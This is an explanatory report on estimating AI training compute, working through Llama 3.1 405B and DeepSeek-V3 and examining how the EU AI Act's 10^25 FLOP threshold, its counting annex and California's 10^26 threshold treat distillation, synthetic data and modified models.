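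A narrow model can go unevaluated at any size, because the 10^25 FLOP presumption applies only to general-purpose models. A model that only designs proteins would probably be outside the presumption even at 10^26 FLOP, though it could plausibly help someone make a toxin. The developer of a chatbot trained with 2 × 10^25 FLOP would normally have to test for that kind of risk.

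## Counting one training run: Llama 3.1 405B and DeepSeek-V3

In 2024 Meta and the Chinese company DeepSeek each published enough about a large language model for outsiders to estimate its training compute. Newer models have overtaken both, but these two are still good examples because anyone can check the arithmetic. Llama 3.1 405B is dense, meaning that it uses every parameter for every token. DeepSeek-V3 uses only a small part of its network for each token, so putting its full size into the standard formula gives a total above the European threshold when the correct total is below it.

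A training run's compute can be estimated either from the model and its training data or from the chips and how long they ran. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) discuss both methods in *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, and mention agreement between them as a way to verify a developer's declared total.

### Where the six comes from

Most of a language model's parameters are weights in matrices. If a weight is 2 and its input is 3, the chip performs two operations in the forward pass. It multiplies the two numbers, then adds the product, 6, to a running total for the output.

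By the time the backward pass reaches this weight, the software has already computed how strongly the error responds to the output. Suppose the error rises by 0.5 for every unit of output. The software then computes two more numbers. The first is the weight's effect on the error, 0.5 × 3 = 1.5, which it adds to the same quantity from other tokens and uses to adjust the weight. The second is the input's effect on the error, 0.5 × 2 = 1, which it adds to the contributions of the other weights that received the same input and passes to the previous layer. The backward pass therefore takes two multiplications and two additions per weight, bringing the total for both passes to six operations. The factor of six goes back to *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), and *CWM* (2025) derives it in the same way.

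Changing the weight takes a few more operations, but these add little to the total because the software changes the weight only once per batch of text. For most of the Llama run, a batch held 16 million tokens.

For Llama 3.1 405B, with 405 billion parameters (P) and 15.6 trillion training tokens (D), the formula 6 × P × D gives

6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25

Meta gives the same figure in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*.

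The number of tokens in a text depends on how the developer splits it up. Meta's scheme for Llama 3 averages 3.94 characters of English per token, up from 3.17 for Llama 2. At that ratio, using the old scheme on the same text would have raised the total to about 4.7 × 10^25. The chips would actually have done more computation, since they would have had more tokens to process.

The formula leaves out part of attention, the step in which the network compares each token with the ones before it. These comparisons multiply numbers derived from the text by each other, not by parameters, so P doesn't account for them. They increase the total by a fraction of roughly S / 12d, where S is the number of tokens in each stretch of text and d is the length of the list of numbers that represents one token. In Llama 3.1 405B, d is 16,384. For stretches of 8,192 tokens, which Meta used for most of the training,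 attention adds about 4%. For the longest stretches, of 131,072 tokens, it adds about two thirds. The formula is therefore a good approximation only for training on short stretches of text.

### Chips, hours and utilisation

The hardware method multiplies four numbers:

C = chips × seconds × peak rate × utilisation

Utilisation is the share of the peak rate that the run achieves. It stays well below 100% because chips have to wait for data from memory and from each other. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025) reports a training step of 19.9 seconds, about two of which were gaps between stages of the work.

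Meta's model card for Llama 3.1 405B lists about 30.84 million chip-hours of training on Nvidia H100s, which have a peak rate of 989 trillion FLOP/s for 16-bit numbers. If the chips had run at that peak throughout, they would have performed 1.1 × 10^26 operations. Meta reports utilisation of 38% to 43%, depending on the number of chips and the length of the texts, so the estimate is between 4.2 × 10^25 and 4.7 × 10^25 operations, or 10% to 25% more than the formula gives.

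Some of the extra may be time when the chips were not doing useful work. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* lists 466 interruptions in 54 days, about one every three hours, mostly from faulty hardware. Meta still spent more than 90% of the elapsed time on useful training. If the 30.84 million hours include the lost time, the hardware estimate could fall by up to a tenth, to between 3.8 × 10^25 and 4.2 × 10^25.

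After a failure, a run restarts from the last saved copy of the model and repeats the work done since then. If each of the 466 interruptions led to ten minutes of repeated work, the repeats would take up 6% of the 54 days. The chips execute these operations twice, but 6 × P × D counts them once, because D doesn't increase when the network reprocesses a batch after a crash.

The formula also leaves out the comparisons in attention and a later training stage on long texts, which used about 800 billion tokens. If that stage came after the 15.6 trillion tokens, as Meta's overview indicates, it adds at least 5%. The chip hours may also include fine-tuning. These items are easily large enough to close the gap, but without a breakdown from Meta, outsiders can't tell how much each one contributed.

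A more basic problem is that the two methods are usually not independent. Engineers usually calculate utilisation by dividing the operations a formula gives for one training step by the number the chips could have done in that time at their peak. Multiplying the chips' peak capacity by this utilisation therefore gives back the formula's total. An independent check would require measuring the operations the chips executed.

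### Recomputing activations

In the example with a weight of 2, the backward pass needed the input, 3, to calculate 0.5 × 3. The software therefore has to keep the intermediate results of the forward pass, called activations, until the backward pass reaches them. A large model's activations may not fit in the chips' memory. In that case, the software usually discards most of them and runs the forward pass again when the backward pass needs them.

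If the software recomputes all activations, the second forward pass adds two operations per parameter per token, which raises the total from 6 × P × D to 8 × P × D without changing the resulting model. A run that comes to 8 × 10^24 operations by the standard formula would then execute about 1.07 × 10^25, so it would be below the European threshold by the formula but above it by operations executed.

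Korthikanti, Casper and colleagues (2022), in *Reducing Activation Recomputation in Large Transformer Models*, showed that most of this recomputation is unnecessary. They kept the activations that take many operations to recompute and discarded only some large ones inside the attention step that take few. Recomputing those added 2.7% to the operations for a language model with 175 billion parameters and 1.6% for one with 530 billion.

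Korthikanti and colleagues measure utilisation in two ways. Model FLOPs utilisation includes only the operations required for one forward and one backward pass, however the software carries them out. Hardware FLOPs utilisation includes everything the chips execute. With full recomputation, their 530-billion-parameter model reached a model utilisation of 42.1%. The chips were running at around 56% of their peak, but a quarter of that work was recomputation. With the new method, model utilisation rose to 54.2% on the same number of chips.

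Meta trained on sequences of 8,192 tokens without recomputing activations. Full recomputation would have raised its total to about 5.1 × 10^25 FLOP. DeepSeek recomputed only a few steps that take little compute.

### DeepSeek-V3: 37 billion parameters or 671 billion

According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), the model has 671 billion parameters, but only 37 billion of them are used for any one token. The model is a mixture of experts, which means that most of the network is divided into separate blocks of weights called experts. Of the model's 61 layers, 58 have 257 experts each, with about 44 million parameters per expert. One expert processes every token. A small part of the network scores how well each of the other 256 suits the token, and the software sends the token only to the eight with the highest scores. The figures in *Memory Analysis on the Training Course of DeepSeek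 Models* (2025) put the experts in a single layer at 11.3 billion parameters in total, of which the nine used for a token account for about 0.4 billion.

DeepSeek trained the model on 14.8 trillion tokens, and the total depends heavily on which number of parameters goes into the formula:

| Parameters counted | 6 × P × D |
|---|---|
| 37 billion (active) | 3.3 × 10^24 |
| 671 billion (all) | 6.0 × 10^25 |

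The first total is a third of the European threshold, and the second is six times the threshold.

The formula should use active parameters. Its six operations per parameter come from processing a token in the forward and backward passes, and the weights in an idle expert are used in neither. The formula was meant for dense models, where the active and total parameter counts are the same. *UberWeb* (2026) counts active parameters in its table of training totals. It gives 1.3 × 10^24 operations for Trinity Large, which has 13 billion active parameters out of 400 billion. Using all 400 billion would give about 4 × 10^25, again moving the total above 10^25.

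This is confirmed for DeepSeek-V3 by its training time, which DeepSeek reports as 2.788 million chip hours on Nvidia H800s. To perform 6.0 × 10^25 operations in that time, each chip would have had to average about 5,900 trillion FLOP/s. Zhao and colleagues' figures imply a 16-bit peak of about 989 trillion FLOP/s, and 8-bit arithmetic at best doubles that. The larger total would have required chips about three times as fast as DeepSeek's.

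The hours alone don't prove that the run stayed below 10^25 operations. At their full 8-bit rate, the chips could have performed 2 × 10^25 operations in that time. To rule out a total above the threshold, a regulator would need either the details of the model or evidence that the chips averaged less than half that rate.

Counting all of DeepSeek-V3's parameters is a bad way to account for its capability, because it counts multiplications that nobody performed. Compute is still an imperfect proxy for risk. By the correct count, training Llama 3.1 405B took more than eleven times as many operations as training DeepSeek-V3, and only Llama is above 10^25. Yet DeepSeek presents DeepSeek-V3 as the strongest open-source base model of its time and its chat version as comparable to GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. All the parameters help to make the model capable, and a dense model with 37 billion parameters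 would probably have done much worse. A regulator worried about efficient models can test what they do or set a separate criterion for size.

### Multiplications by zero

DeepSeek's formula for a layer includes all 256 selectable experts. It multiplies each expert's output by a weight and adds up the results, with a weight of zero for the 248 experts that the token doesn't use. DeepSeek's software skips those 248. A program that followed the formula literally would run them too and multiply their outputs by zero, producing the same model with about 18 times as many operations. As with Strassen's method of multiplying matrices, the function being calculated doesn't determine the number of operations.

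Attention contains zeros as well. The network has to predict each token without seeing the ones that follow, so it doesn't need nearly half of the table that compares every token in a text with every other. Some software calculates the whole table and then blanks out the unneeded half, while other software skips most of it. Engineers also differ on whether to count that half. Zhao and colleagues give both figures for the same DeepSeek-V3 training setup. Each chip ran at 432 trillion FLOP/s, or 43.7% utilisation, if the whole table is counted, and at 385 trillion FLOP/s, or 38.9%, if only the useful half is counted.

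Since the setup processed 272.8 billion tokens a day on 2,048 chips, the two rates correspond to about 280 billion and 250 billion operations per token. The unused half of the table accounts for the 30 billion difference. The useful half should take about as many operations, which leaves 220 billion for everything else, very close to the 222 billion that the formula gives for 37 billion active parameters.

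A third case is the embedding, a table in which the network looks up a row of numbers for each token. The lookup takes no arithmetic, but it is mathematically the same as multiplying the table by a list that has a single 1 and zeros everywhere else. *Honey, I Shrunk the Language* (2023) counts it as a full matrix multiplication, following an influential 2022 study, while *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* leaves the table out of P. *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (2024) also excludes the table but includes the final layer, which turns the network's numbers into token probabilities and does require multiplication.

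This table holds about 0.5% of the parameters of Llama 3.1 405B, so the choice hardly affects its total. In the smallest Llama 3.1 model, with 8 billion parameters, the share is about 6.5%. *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025) identifies leaving out embeddings as a main reason researchers had disagreed about how fast model size should grow with compute.

### One run at 33% and 17% utilisation

Dividing 3.3 × 10^24 operations by DeepSeek's 2.788 million chip hours gives an average of about 327 trillion FLOP/s per chip. That is 33% of the 16-bit peak, or 17% of the 8-bit peak.

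Neither percentage is quite right, because DeepSeek mixed the two formats. It used 8-bit numbers for most of the matrix multiplications but kept attention, the embedding and a few other sensitive steps at higher precision. The hardware method requires the peak rate and the utilisation to refer to the same format. If an outsider knows the chip hours and guesses a utilisation of 40%, the 16-bit peak gives a reasonable estimate of 4.0 × 10^24, but the 8-bit peak gives 7.9 × 10^24 for the same run. Export rules instead account for precision by giving more weight to operations on longer numbers.

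The 33% is also lower than the 38.9% that Zhao and colleagues report against the 16-bit peak, but two adjustments account for the difference. Adding the useful half of attention raises the count from 222 billion to 250 billion operations per token, and utilisation from 33% to 37%. The 2.788 million hours also include 119,000 for extending the length of text the model can handle and 5,000 for fine-tuning, but the 14.8 trillion tokens cover only the main run. Leaving out those hours raises utilisation to 39%.

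DeepSeek trained V3 with an extra module that predicts one token further ahead. Users of the finished model can discard the module, but it adds about 4% to the training arithmetic. A formula based on the size of the released model leaves out this work.

### Arithmetic, convention and measurement

The table compares the main counts. The row for full recomputation is hypothetical, since neither company used it for the main run.

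| Method | Llama 3.1 405B | DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|
| 6PD with active parameters | 3.8 × 10^25 | 3.3 × 10^24 |
| The same plus the useful half of attention | 3.9 × 10^25 | 3.7 × 10^24 |
| The same plus all of attention | 4.1 × 10^25 | 4.1 × 10^24 |
| 8PD, with full recomputation | 5.1 × 10^25 | 4.4 × 10^24 |
| Chip hours and reported utilisation | 4.2–4.7 × 10^25 | 3.9 × 10^24 |
| 6PD with all parameters | 3.8 × 10^25 | 6.0 × 10^25 |

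Given the parameters, the tokens and the operations to include, the count is arithmetic, so two people who disagree about the answer can find the mistake. Skipping an idle expert or the masked half of the attention matrix provably leaves the model's output unchanged.

Whether to count the operations a model needs or the operations the chips perform is a convention. *How Well Do Large-Scale Chemical Language Models Transfer to Downstream Tasks?* (2026) uses 6PD, a count of the first kind, for all its experiments so that differences in software don't affect the comparison. Under a law that counts this way, a developer who recomputes activations because memory is short doesn't face extra duties for an identical model. A count of executed operations is easier to compare with chip hours and electricity use, but it also includes operations wasted by crashes and inefficient software.

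Heim and Koessler note that there is no standard method for measuring training compute. They don't consider the exact details critical, because the compute used for the largest runs grows about fourfold a year. This seems right for most of the choices in the table, which change the total by a third or less, unless a model is close to a threshold. But counting all of DeepSeek-V3's parameters changes the total by a factor of 18, or about two years of growth at that rate, so a rule has to specify which parameters to count.

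Other inputs have to be recorded for each run, including the number of tokens the network processed, the number of experts that worked on each token, how much the software recomputed, and how long the chips ran. A published total may not come from such records. DeepSeek gives 2.664 million chip hours for the main run, which is exactly 14.8 times the 180,000 hours it reports per trillion tokens. It may have multiplied a typical speed by the number of tokens, in which case the total would leave out time lost to failures, and comparing it with the 6PD total would be a weaker check than it appears. A regulator who wanted a better check would need the chips' logs.

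## The EU's 10^25 threshold: which work is charged to a model

A training run accounts for only part of the computation behind a model. The developer may also use an older model to write some of the training text, train other models to score answers, start from pretrained weights, and run failed experiments. The AI Act defines only in general terms which work counts towards its threshold of 10^25 operations. The details are in an annex to the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines, and a single exclusion in that annex can change a model's total more than tenfold.

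### What "or assignment" adds

Article 3(67) of the Act defines a floating-point operation as "any mathematical operation or assignment involving floating-point numbers". In programming, an assignment stores a value under a name and needn't involve any arithmetic. Engineers normally leave assignments out when they count FLOP.

For each weight, the forward pass takes two operations, a multiplication and an addition to a running total. If the program then stores the new total, a literal reading of Article 3(67) counts that assignment as a third operation. If it also stores the product separately before adding it, the count is four. Over a whole training run, these readings would turn the usual six operations per parameter per token into nine or twelve. Llama 3.3 70B would come to about 9.5 × 10^24 operations at nine, just below the threshold, and 1.3 × 10^25 at twelve. The difference would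 depend only on how the software stores intermediate results. Copying parameters from one chip to another could add more assignments without any arithmetic.

The European Commission ignores assignments in practice. Its formula, 6 × P × D, has no term for them, and its hardware method uses the chips' peak rates, which cover only arithmetic. But the guidelines aren't binding and the Article is, so a court could in theory count assignments. It is hard to see why a court would want to, since the total would then depend on software details unrelated to risk.

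Read literally, the definition also covers only floating-point numbers, so a model trained entirely in whole-number arithmetic would have a total of zero. The Commission's instruction to count all operations equally, whatever their floating-point precision, doesn't change this, because it only makes operations in longer and shorter floating-point formats count the same.

The Commission could still argue for counting such a model, because Article 3(67) describes floating-point numbers as typically a whole number scaled by an exponent. Engineers who calculate with short whole numbers often give each block of them a shared scale factor, so the numbers arguably fit that description even though the chip multiplies whole numbers. The Commission could also apply 6 × P × D as an equivalence count, as it could for optical chips. The question will stay theoretical as long as developers train their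 largest models in floating-point formats, as DeepSeek did even for its 8-bit arithmetic.

### From the total to the evaluation

Under Article 51, a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning that it matches or exceeds the most advanced models. Article 51(2) presumes that a model has them when "the cumulative amount of computation used for its training" is above 10^25 FLOP. Under Recital 111, in the Act's preamble, this cumulative total includes work "intended to enhance the capabilities of the model prior to deployment", such as pre-training (the long first run on a large dataset), synthetic data generation and fine-tuning (later, shorter training that adjusts the model's behaviour).

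The European Commission expects providers to estimate a model's total compute before the large pre-training run starts. If the estimate is above the threshold, the provider must notify the Commission within two weeks, giving the total to two significant figures and explaining how it was calculated. A provider with a lower estimate has to keep monitoring the total for as long as the model exists, because any further training it does on the model counts toward it.

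Article 55 then requires the provider to evaluate the model with up-to-date methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model do something dangerous. The Commission interprets the duty to assess and reduce systemic risks as ongoing, with more thorough checks at regular intervals and before important decisions about the model.

A provider can contest the presumption by showing that its model is not among the most advanced, for example with benchmark results. The provider bears the burden of proof, and its duties continue while the Commission considers the case. The provider can't argue that its safeguards make the model safe, because in the Commission's view such a model still poses systemic risks, which the provider must keep managing.

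### Work that counts

As a general rule, the European Commission wants providers to count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities. This always includes compute that directly contributes to updating the parameters, such as the forward and backward passes of pre-training and fine-tuning.

Forward passes that generate synthetic data count too, unless the data is publicly accessible. The provider has to include the compute used to generate text that it then throws away. In the Commission's example, a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10. The compute for all 100 counts, because the developer needed all of them to find the 10.

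Counting discarded samples can greatly increase a model's total. A dense model with 405 billion parameters uses about 8.1 × 10^11 operations to generate one token. If it generates ten trillion tokens and the developer keeps one trillion, generating all of them takes 8.1 × 10^24 operations, while generating the kept tokens accounts for 8.1 × 10^23. If all the generation counts, a new model trained on the kept tokens would reach the threshold after another 1.9 × 10^24 operations.

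For Llama 3.3, by contrast, data generation adds little to the total. If Llama 3.1 405B generated the 25 million synthetic examples, at an average of 1,000 tokens each, and Meta kept one in ten, generating them all, including the discarded ones, would have taken about 2 × 10^23 operations. That raises the total from 6.3 × 10^24 to 6.5 × 10^24. Llama 3.3 could cross the threshold only if the larger model's own training were also counted.

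If a developer averages the weights of two models, or starts a new model from the weights of an old one, the compute used to train the original weights also counts toward the new model's total under the annex. Merging two independently trained models of 6 × 10^24 FLOP each would produce a model with a total of 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP.

Developers often merge two fine-tuned versions of the same base model, and adding the two versions' totals then counts the base model's training twice. If training the base took 5.5 × 10^24 operations and each fine-tuning took 5 × 10^23, the totals add up to 1.2 × 10^25, but the chips performed only 6.5 × 10^24 operations. The annex doesn't address this case. Counting each operation once seems the natural reading, since the Act refers to an amount of computation, not a sum of model totals.

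A provider may need two different totals for one model. The Commission counts only compute that directly contributes to parameter updates when it uses the 10^23 FLOP indicator to decide whether a model is general-purpose. Company A's total is therefore 8 × 10^24 FLOP for that indicator and 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP for the 10^25 systemic-risk threshold.

### Work that doesn't count

The European Commission lists exclusions and warns that the list may change as the technology does. The list includes publicly accessible synthetic data because developers may be unable to distinguish it from other data on the internet. This practical reason applies less well to Company B, which generated its own text before publishing it and knows exactly how much compute that took.

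Evaluations and red-teaming (attacking the model to find its weaknesses) don't count toward the threshold, because they measure the model without improving it. Excluding them also avoids giving developers just below the threshold a reason to test less.

Research compute is also exempt if it improves the model only through what people learn from it. For example, if engineers spend 10^24 FLOP comparing training methods and then use the best one, the FLOP spent on the comparison don't count toward the threshold. The exemption covers failed experiments in generating synthetic data, as long as the developer discards the results.

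That last exemption is difficult to reconcile with the rule on discarded samples. Suppose a developer generates ten batches of text by ten different methods, trains a small test model on each, and uses only the batch that worked best. The other nine could be failed experiments, which don't count, or discarded samples, which do. The Commission counts discarded samples because the developer needed them to find the good ones, and that reason seems to apply here too. But the wording of the exclusion would support a developer who called the nine batches experiments. The operations are the same either way, so a regulator would have to look at how the developer organised the work.

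The annex also excludes the compute used to train auxiliary models, such as reward models. A reward model scores the main model's answers, and the developer then adjusts the main model so that its answers score higher. The exclusion covers training the reward model but not running it to score millions of answers. Those forward passes should probably count under the general rule, since they contribute to the main model's capabilities.

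Distillation is treated the same way. The compute used to train the parent model, or teacher, doesn't count, but the forward passes it runs to generate private training data do. The teacher's training compute is excluded even if a model trains on its own outputs. Recomputing activations to save memory doesn't count either.

A provider may estimate training compute by any method that is, in its best judgement, accurate to within 30% of the figure it reports. If it reports 8 × 10^24 FLOP, the true total could be anywhere from 5.6 × 10^24 to 1.04 × 10^25. Any reported figure between about 7.7 × 10^24 and 1.4 × 10^25 could therefore belong to a model whose true total is on the other side of the threshold. The Commission allows this margin because providers often have to estimate before they have finished training. That justifies a wide margin for the first notification, but less so for a finished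 run with complete logs. The provider must document its assumptions, so the Commission can check them.

### Models that another company modifies

Many companies download a model and train it further. The European Commission treats such a company as the provider of a new model only if the change is significant. Its indicative test is whether the modification took more than a third of the compute that went into the original. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, this happens only in exceptional circumstances.

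For Llama 3.1 405B, a third of the original training compute is about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP, enough to train the model on another 5.2 trillion tokens. A company that used more than this modifying it would have to notify the Commission and take on the full duties for models with systemic risk, since the original already counts as one. If the company can't find out or estimate the original total, it uses a third of the legal threshold, or about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP for models with systemic risk.

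The Commission chose a relative limit because training a larger model on the same amount of new text takes more compute. A fixed limit would therefore allow much bigger changes to a small model than to a large one. But the relative limit has an odd result for very large models, since a company could use 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP to modify Llama 3.1 405B without reaching a third of the model's original training compute, although a new model trained with the same amount would be above the Act's threshold.

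Two companies can also train a model past the threshold in stages without either normally having to evaluate the result for systemic risk. Suppose one company trains a model with 9 × 10^24 FLOP and another trains it further with 2 × 10^24. The result contains 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP of training, but the first company's model is below 10^25, and the second company used less than a third of the original compute, so by this indicator it is not a provider. A single company that did all the training would normally have to evaluate the model. The second company could still count as a provider, because the one-third figure is only an indication. The underlying test is whether the modification significantly changed the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk.

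### A student at 3 × 10^24 or 4.3 × 10^25

The choice of what to count matters most in distillation. Suppose a developer trains a teacher model with 4 × 10^25 FLOP, uses it to generate private training data with another 10^24 FLOP, and then trains a small student model on that data with 2 × 10^24 FLOP.

| What counts | Calculation (× 10^24) | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Guidelines of July 2025 | 2 + 1 | 3 × 10^24 |
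| The same, if the data is publicly accessible | 2 | 2 × 10^24 |
| Everything, including the teacher's training | 2 + 1 + 40 | 4.3 × 10^25 |

People can agree on every number in the middle column and still disagree by a factor of 14 about the total, because they disagree about which of the measured operations belong to the student. Further measurement of the chips would not resolve this.

There are good reasons to leave the teacher's compute out of a student's total. If it were counted, a teacher with 4 × 10^25 FLOP could be used to train a hundred students, and each would have a total above 4 × 10^25, even one that trained for a few hours and can barely write a sentence. The total would reflect the teacher's compute more than the student's abilities. A developer who rents access to another company's teacher may also not know how much compute went into it.

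At 4 × 10^25, the teacher is above the threshold, so its provider must also evaluate it once it is on the European market. It may count as on the market even if the developer keeps it in-house and sells only the student. The European Commission regards a model as on the market if a company uses it internally for something essential to a product it offers to others, and producing the student could well qualify.

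But the exclusion conflicts with the Commission's general rule, which is to count whatever contributes to a model's capabilities. The teacher's training contributed to the student's capabilities, probably more than anything else did. Evaluating the teacher also doesn't test the student, which could have learned much of the teacher's skill without its tendency to refuse dangerous requests.

The treatment of weights makes the exclusion look more arbitrary. If the developer had made the student by cutting down the teacher's network and training what was left with 2 × 10^24 FLOP, the annex would add the teacher's 4 × 10^25, for a total of 4.2 × 10^25. Two students of the same size and ability could therefore be on opposite sides of the threshold because one learned from the teacher's text and the other started from its weights. This distinction probably has little to do with risk, though it can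 be defended on the grounds that inherited weights are physically part of the new model, while the teacher's text is only data.

Lawyers have read the guidelines differently on this point. According to DLA Piper's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), the original model's FLOP count towards distilled versions. But the annex lists the training of parent models among the compute that providers need not include, so this reading seems wrong.

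The confusion may come from another paragraph, where the European Commission lists distillation among the techniques that make it hard to tell one model from another. Everything a provider later develops from a large pre-training run counts as the same model. A provider's lightly distilled version of its own model might therefore count as the original, and the same duties would then apply to it regardless of what the annex excludes. Llama 3.3 70B is probably a separate model, because Meta trained it on 15 trillion tokens, which looks like a large pre-training run in its own right. The student in the example is harder to classify, since all its training data came from the teacher.

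### The working paper of April 2025

The Commission's AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models, consulted the public on an earlier version of the guidelines. Its *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines* counted compute from activities that are part of training or feed directly into it. This included synthetic data generation but excluded research, prototypes, small test runs and other work before the large pre-training run.

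Among other differences from the final text that affect the totals, the working paper had no exemption for public synthetic data, so Company B would have had the same total as Company A, 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP. This result is fairer, but the rule is hard to apply when a developer downloads text without knowing that a model wrote it. The final text solves that problem but exempts too much. It could have exempted only data published by someone other than the developer.

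Before settling on 30%, the AI Office presumed that approximations were valid if they changed the result by less than 5%. At the same time, it acknowledged that a developer who buys synthetic data may not know how much the seller discarded, and proposed to accept reasonable estimates. The wider margin better reflects this uncertainty, though even 30% may be too strict for a developer who can't tell whether the seller kept half of the samples or a tenth.

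The working paper set fixed limits for modified models at a third of the legal thresholds. A company that modified Llama 3.1 405B would have become responsible for it once the modification used about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, a quarter of the amount in the final text. A second condition covered a company whose modification brought a smaller model's combined total above 10^25 FLOP, if the company could be expected to know the original figure. This would have closed the gap in the example with 9 × 10^24 and 2 × 10^24 FLOP. The AI Office explained that nobody would otherwise have assessed the combined model for systemic risk, which still seems a sound reason.

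The final text corrects the working paper's mistake of giving mixture of experts as an example of combining smaller models, for which it proposed counting the training of the original models. The experts in a model such as DeepSeek-V3 are parts of one network that learn together, so there are no earlier models to add. The working paper defined P in the formula 6 × P × D as the parameters active in each forward pass, whereas the final text defines P as all the parameters and offers the formula only for dense models. For DeepSeek-V3, a provider has to count the operations in each pass instead, and that number again depends on the active parameters.

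### Industry's narrow count and a broader alternative

In 2024, the Frontier Model Forum, an association of large technology companies, published a brief on measuring compute. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) compares the brief with the Commission's draft and with its own seven principles. According to the paper, the Forum would exclude open resources and the training of a teacher model. The student model in the example would therefore count for at most 3 × 10^24 FLOP.

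A narrow count is easier to produce, because a developer can take most of the figures from a single project's records and doesn't have to decide how much of its earlier research contributed to the model. The objection is that companies in the Forum train many of the models that such rules cover, and that the work they would leave out can account for most of a model's quality.

Casper and colleagues call this the distillation loophole. Their example is DeepSeek-V3, which learned partly from the outputs of another DeepSeek model, R1. V3's widely quoted training budget of $6 million leaves out the cost of R1. They would count all the technical costs and compute a developer spends upstream of the final system, including teacher models, data preparation, discarded branches of training and recomputation. They would also count multiplications by zero if the chips carry them out.

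DeepSeek built R1 on the base version of V3. If each model's total includes the other's, the sum never ends. A broad count therefore has to list each operation once, and the developer has to keep records of which runs fed into which.

Casper and colleagues would exempt existing open resources from their broad count, because records of how they were made are often poor and because anyone can use them anyway. A developer could abuse this exemption by publishing a half-finished component and then building on it, so they suggest still counting whatever the same developer released in, say, the six months before development began. If Company B published its synthetic text shortly before training on it, this rule would raise its total to 1.2 × 10^25, the same as Company A's.

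Casper and colleagues would also exempt work that serves only to reduce risks to society, such as training a model to refuse criminal requests. The Commission's annex counts this training because it updates the parameters. Exempting it would remove a small disincentive to making a model safer, but it would also give developers a reason to relabel ordinary improvements as safety work. Casper and colleagues recognise this and would require a justification that an auditor can check.

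Their proposal wouldn't fully close the loophole. It covers the compute the developer itself uses, along with its purchases and formal partnerships. A company that pays to query a competitor's model would have to count the queries, but apparently not the competitor's training run. In the example, a student model whose developer paid to query the teacher would still have a total of 3 × 10^24 FLOP.

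Under the other principles, developers could use reasonable estimates but would have to submit itemised reports that auditors can check, and regulators would revise the standards perhaps every three or six months. There would also be a cost threshold, because a developer can replace machine-written data with human-written data, which is expensive but takes no compute. This threshold would help when a developer rents a teacher model, because the bill is easier to audit than the provider's compute. But prices change, so the same training run could be above the threshold one year and below it the next. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that detailed reports would be a burden and could expose sensitive information.

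The broad count is better at preventing evasion, while the Commission's count probably better reflects the compute used to make an individual student. For a law meant to decide who must test a model, missing a capable student seems worse than testing a weak one unnecessarily, which argues for including teachers, at least the developer's own. The Commission can also designate a student as posing systemic risk if its capabilities match those of the most advanced models, but somebody has to notice the student first, whereas a threshold is meant to identify such models automatically.

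### Enforcement and an ageing threshold

The duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026, according to Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable* (2026). It can now demand information, evaluate a model itself, order its recall and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* give providers until 2 August 2027 to comply for models that were on the market before August 2025, which include Llama 3.1 405B.

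It isn't entirely clear which version of the guidelines the Commission will use. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) reports that the Commission issued guidelines on general-purpose models in 2026, but gives the date as 28 April in one place and 18 July in another. Most likely, the Commission formally adopted the July 2025 text unchanged. *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* (artificialintelligenceact.eu, 2025) described that text as a draft that the Commission would adopt once it was translated into all EU languages.

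Mayer Brown's details, including the figure of 10^23 FLOP, match the 2025 text. The European Commission's download page for its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) is still dated 18 July 2025 and lists no revision. None of these sources compares the two versions line by line, so a provider close to the threshold should check the adopted annex before relying on an exclusion.

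There is more pressure to change the threshold itself. In *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (April 2026), Bertuzzi wrote that the threshold reflected 2023 technology and that tens of models would probably pass it within months. Experts and EU governments had asked for an update, but the Commission had not committed to one.

The threshold stays at 10^25 FLOP, but "high-impact capabilities" are those that match the most advanced models of the day, and the European Commission expects that level to rise. A model that took 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP would have been close to the frontier in 2023. In 2026 its provider has a fair chance of rebutting the presumption of high-impact capabilities, especially since the Commission will consider how far the total exceeds the threshold. As more such models appear, the Commission will have to spend more time reviewing rebuttals.

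Under Article 51(3), the Commission can change the threshold through a delegated act, a kind of secondary legislation, without reopening the whole Act. If it raised the threshold, providers would have to evaluate fewer models, but the treatment of distillation would become more important. With a threshold of 10^26 FLOP, the teacher in the example would also fall below it, so the presumption would apply to neither model, even if the student's total included the teacher's training.

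## California's 10^26 threshold and GPT-5

California's frontier AI law, SB 53, sets its threshold at 10^26 operations, ten times the European figure. That may be too high to cover GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025 as its most capable model. OpenAI hasn't published how much compute it used to train GPT-5, but Epoch AI thinks it was probably less than for GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had released about six months earlier.

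### From a presidential order to a state law

Both the number and the unit come from Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023. The order required the Commerce Department to decide which models companies should report to the government (Federal Register, 2023). Until it did, companies had to report any model trained with more than 10^26 "integer or floating-point operations", or more than 10^23 if the training data were mostly biological sequences, such as DNA. They also had to report any large computing cluster that could perform 10^20 operations per second. At its full rate, such a cluster would reach 10^26 operations in about twelve days.

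The reports had to cover a company's training plans, its protection of the model's weights and the results of any red-teaming. President Trump rescinded the order on 20 January 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*.

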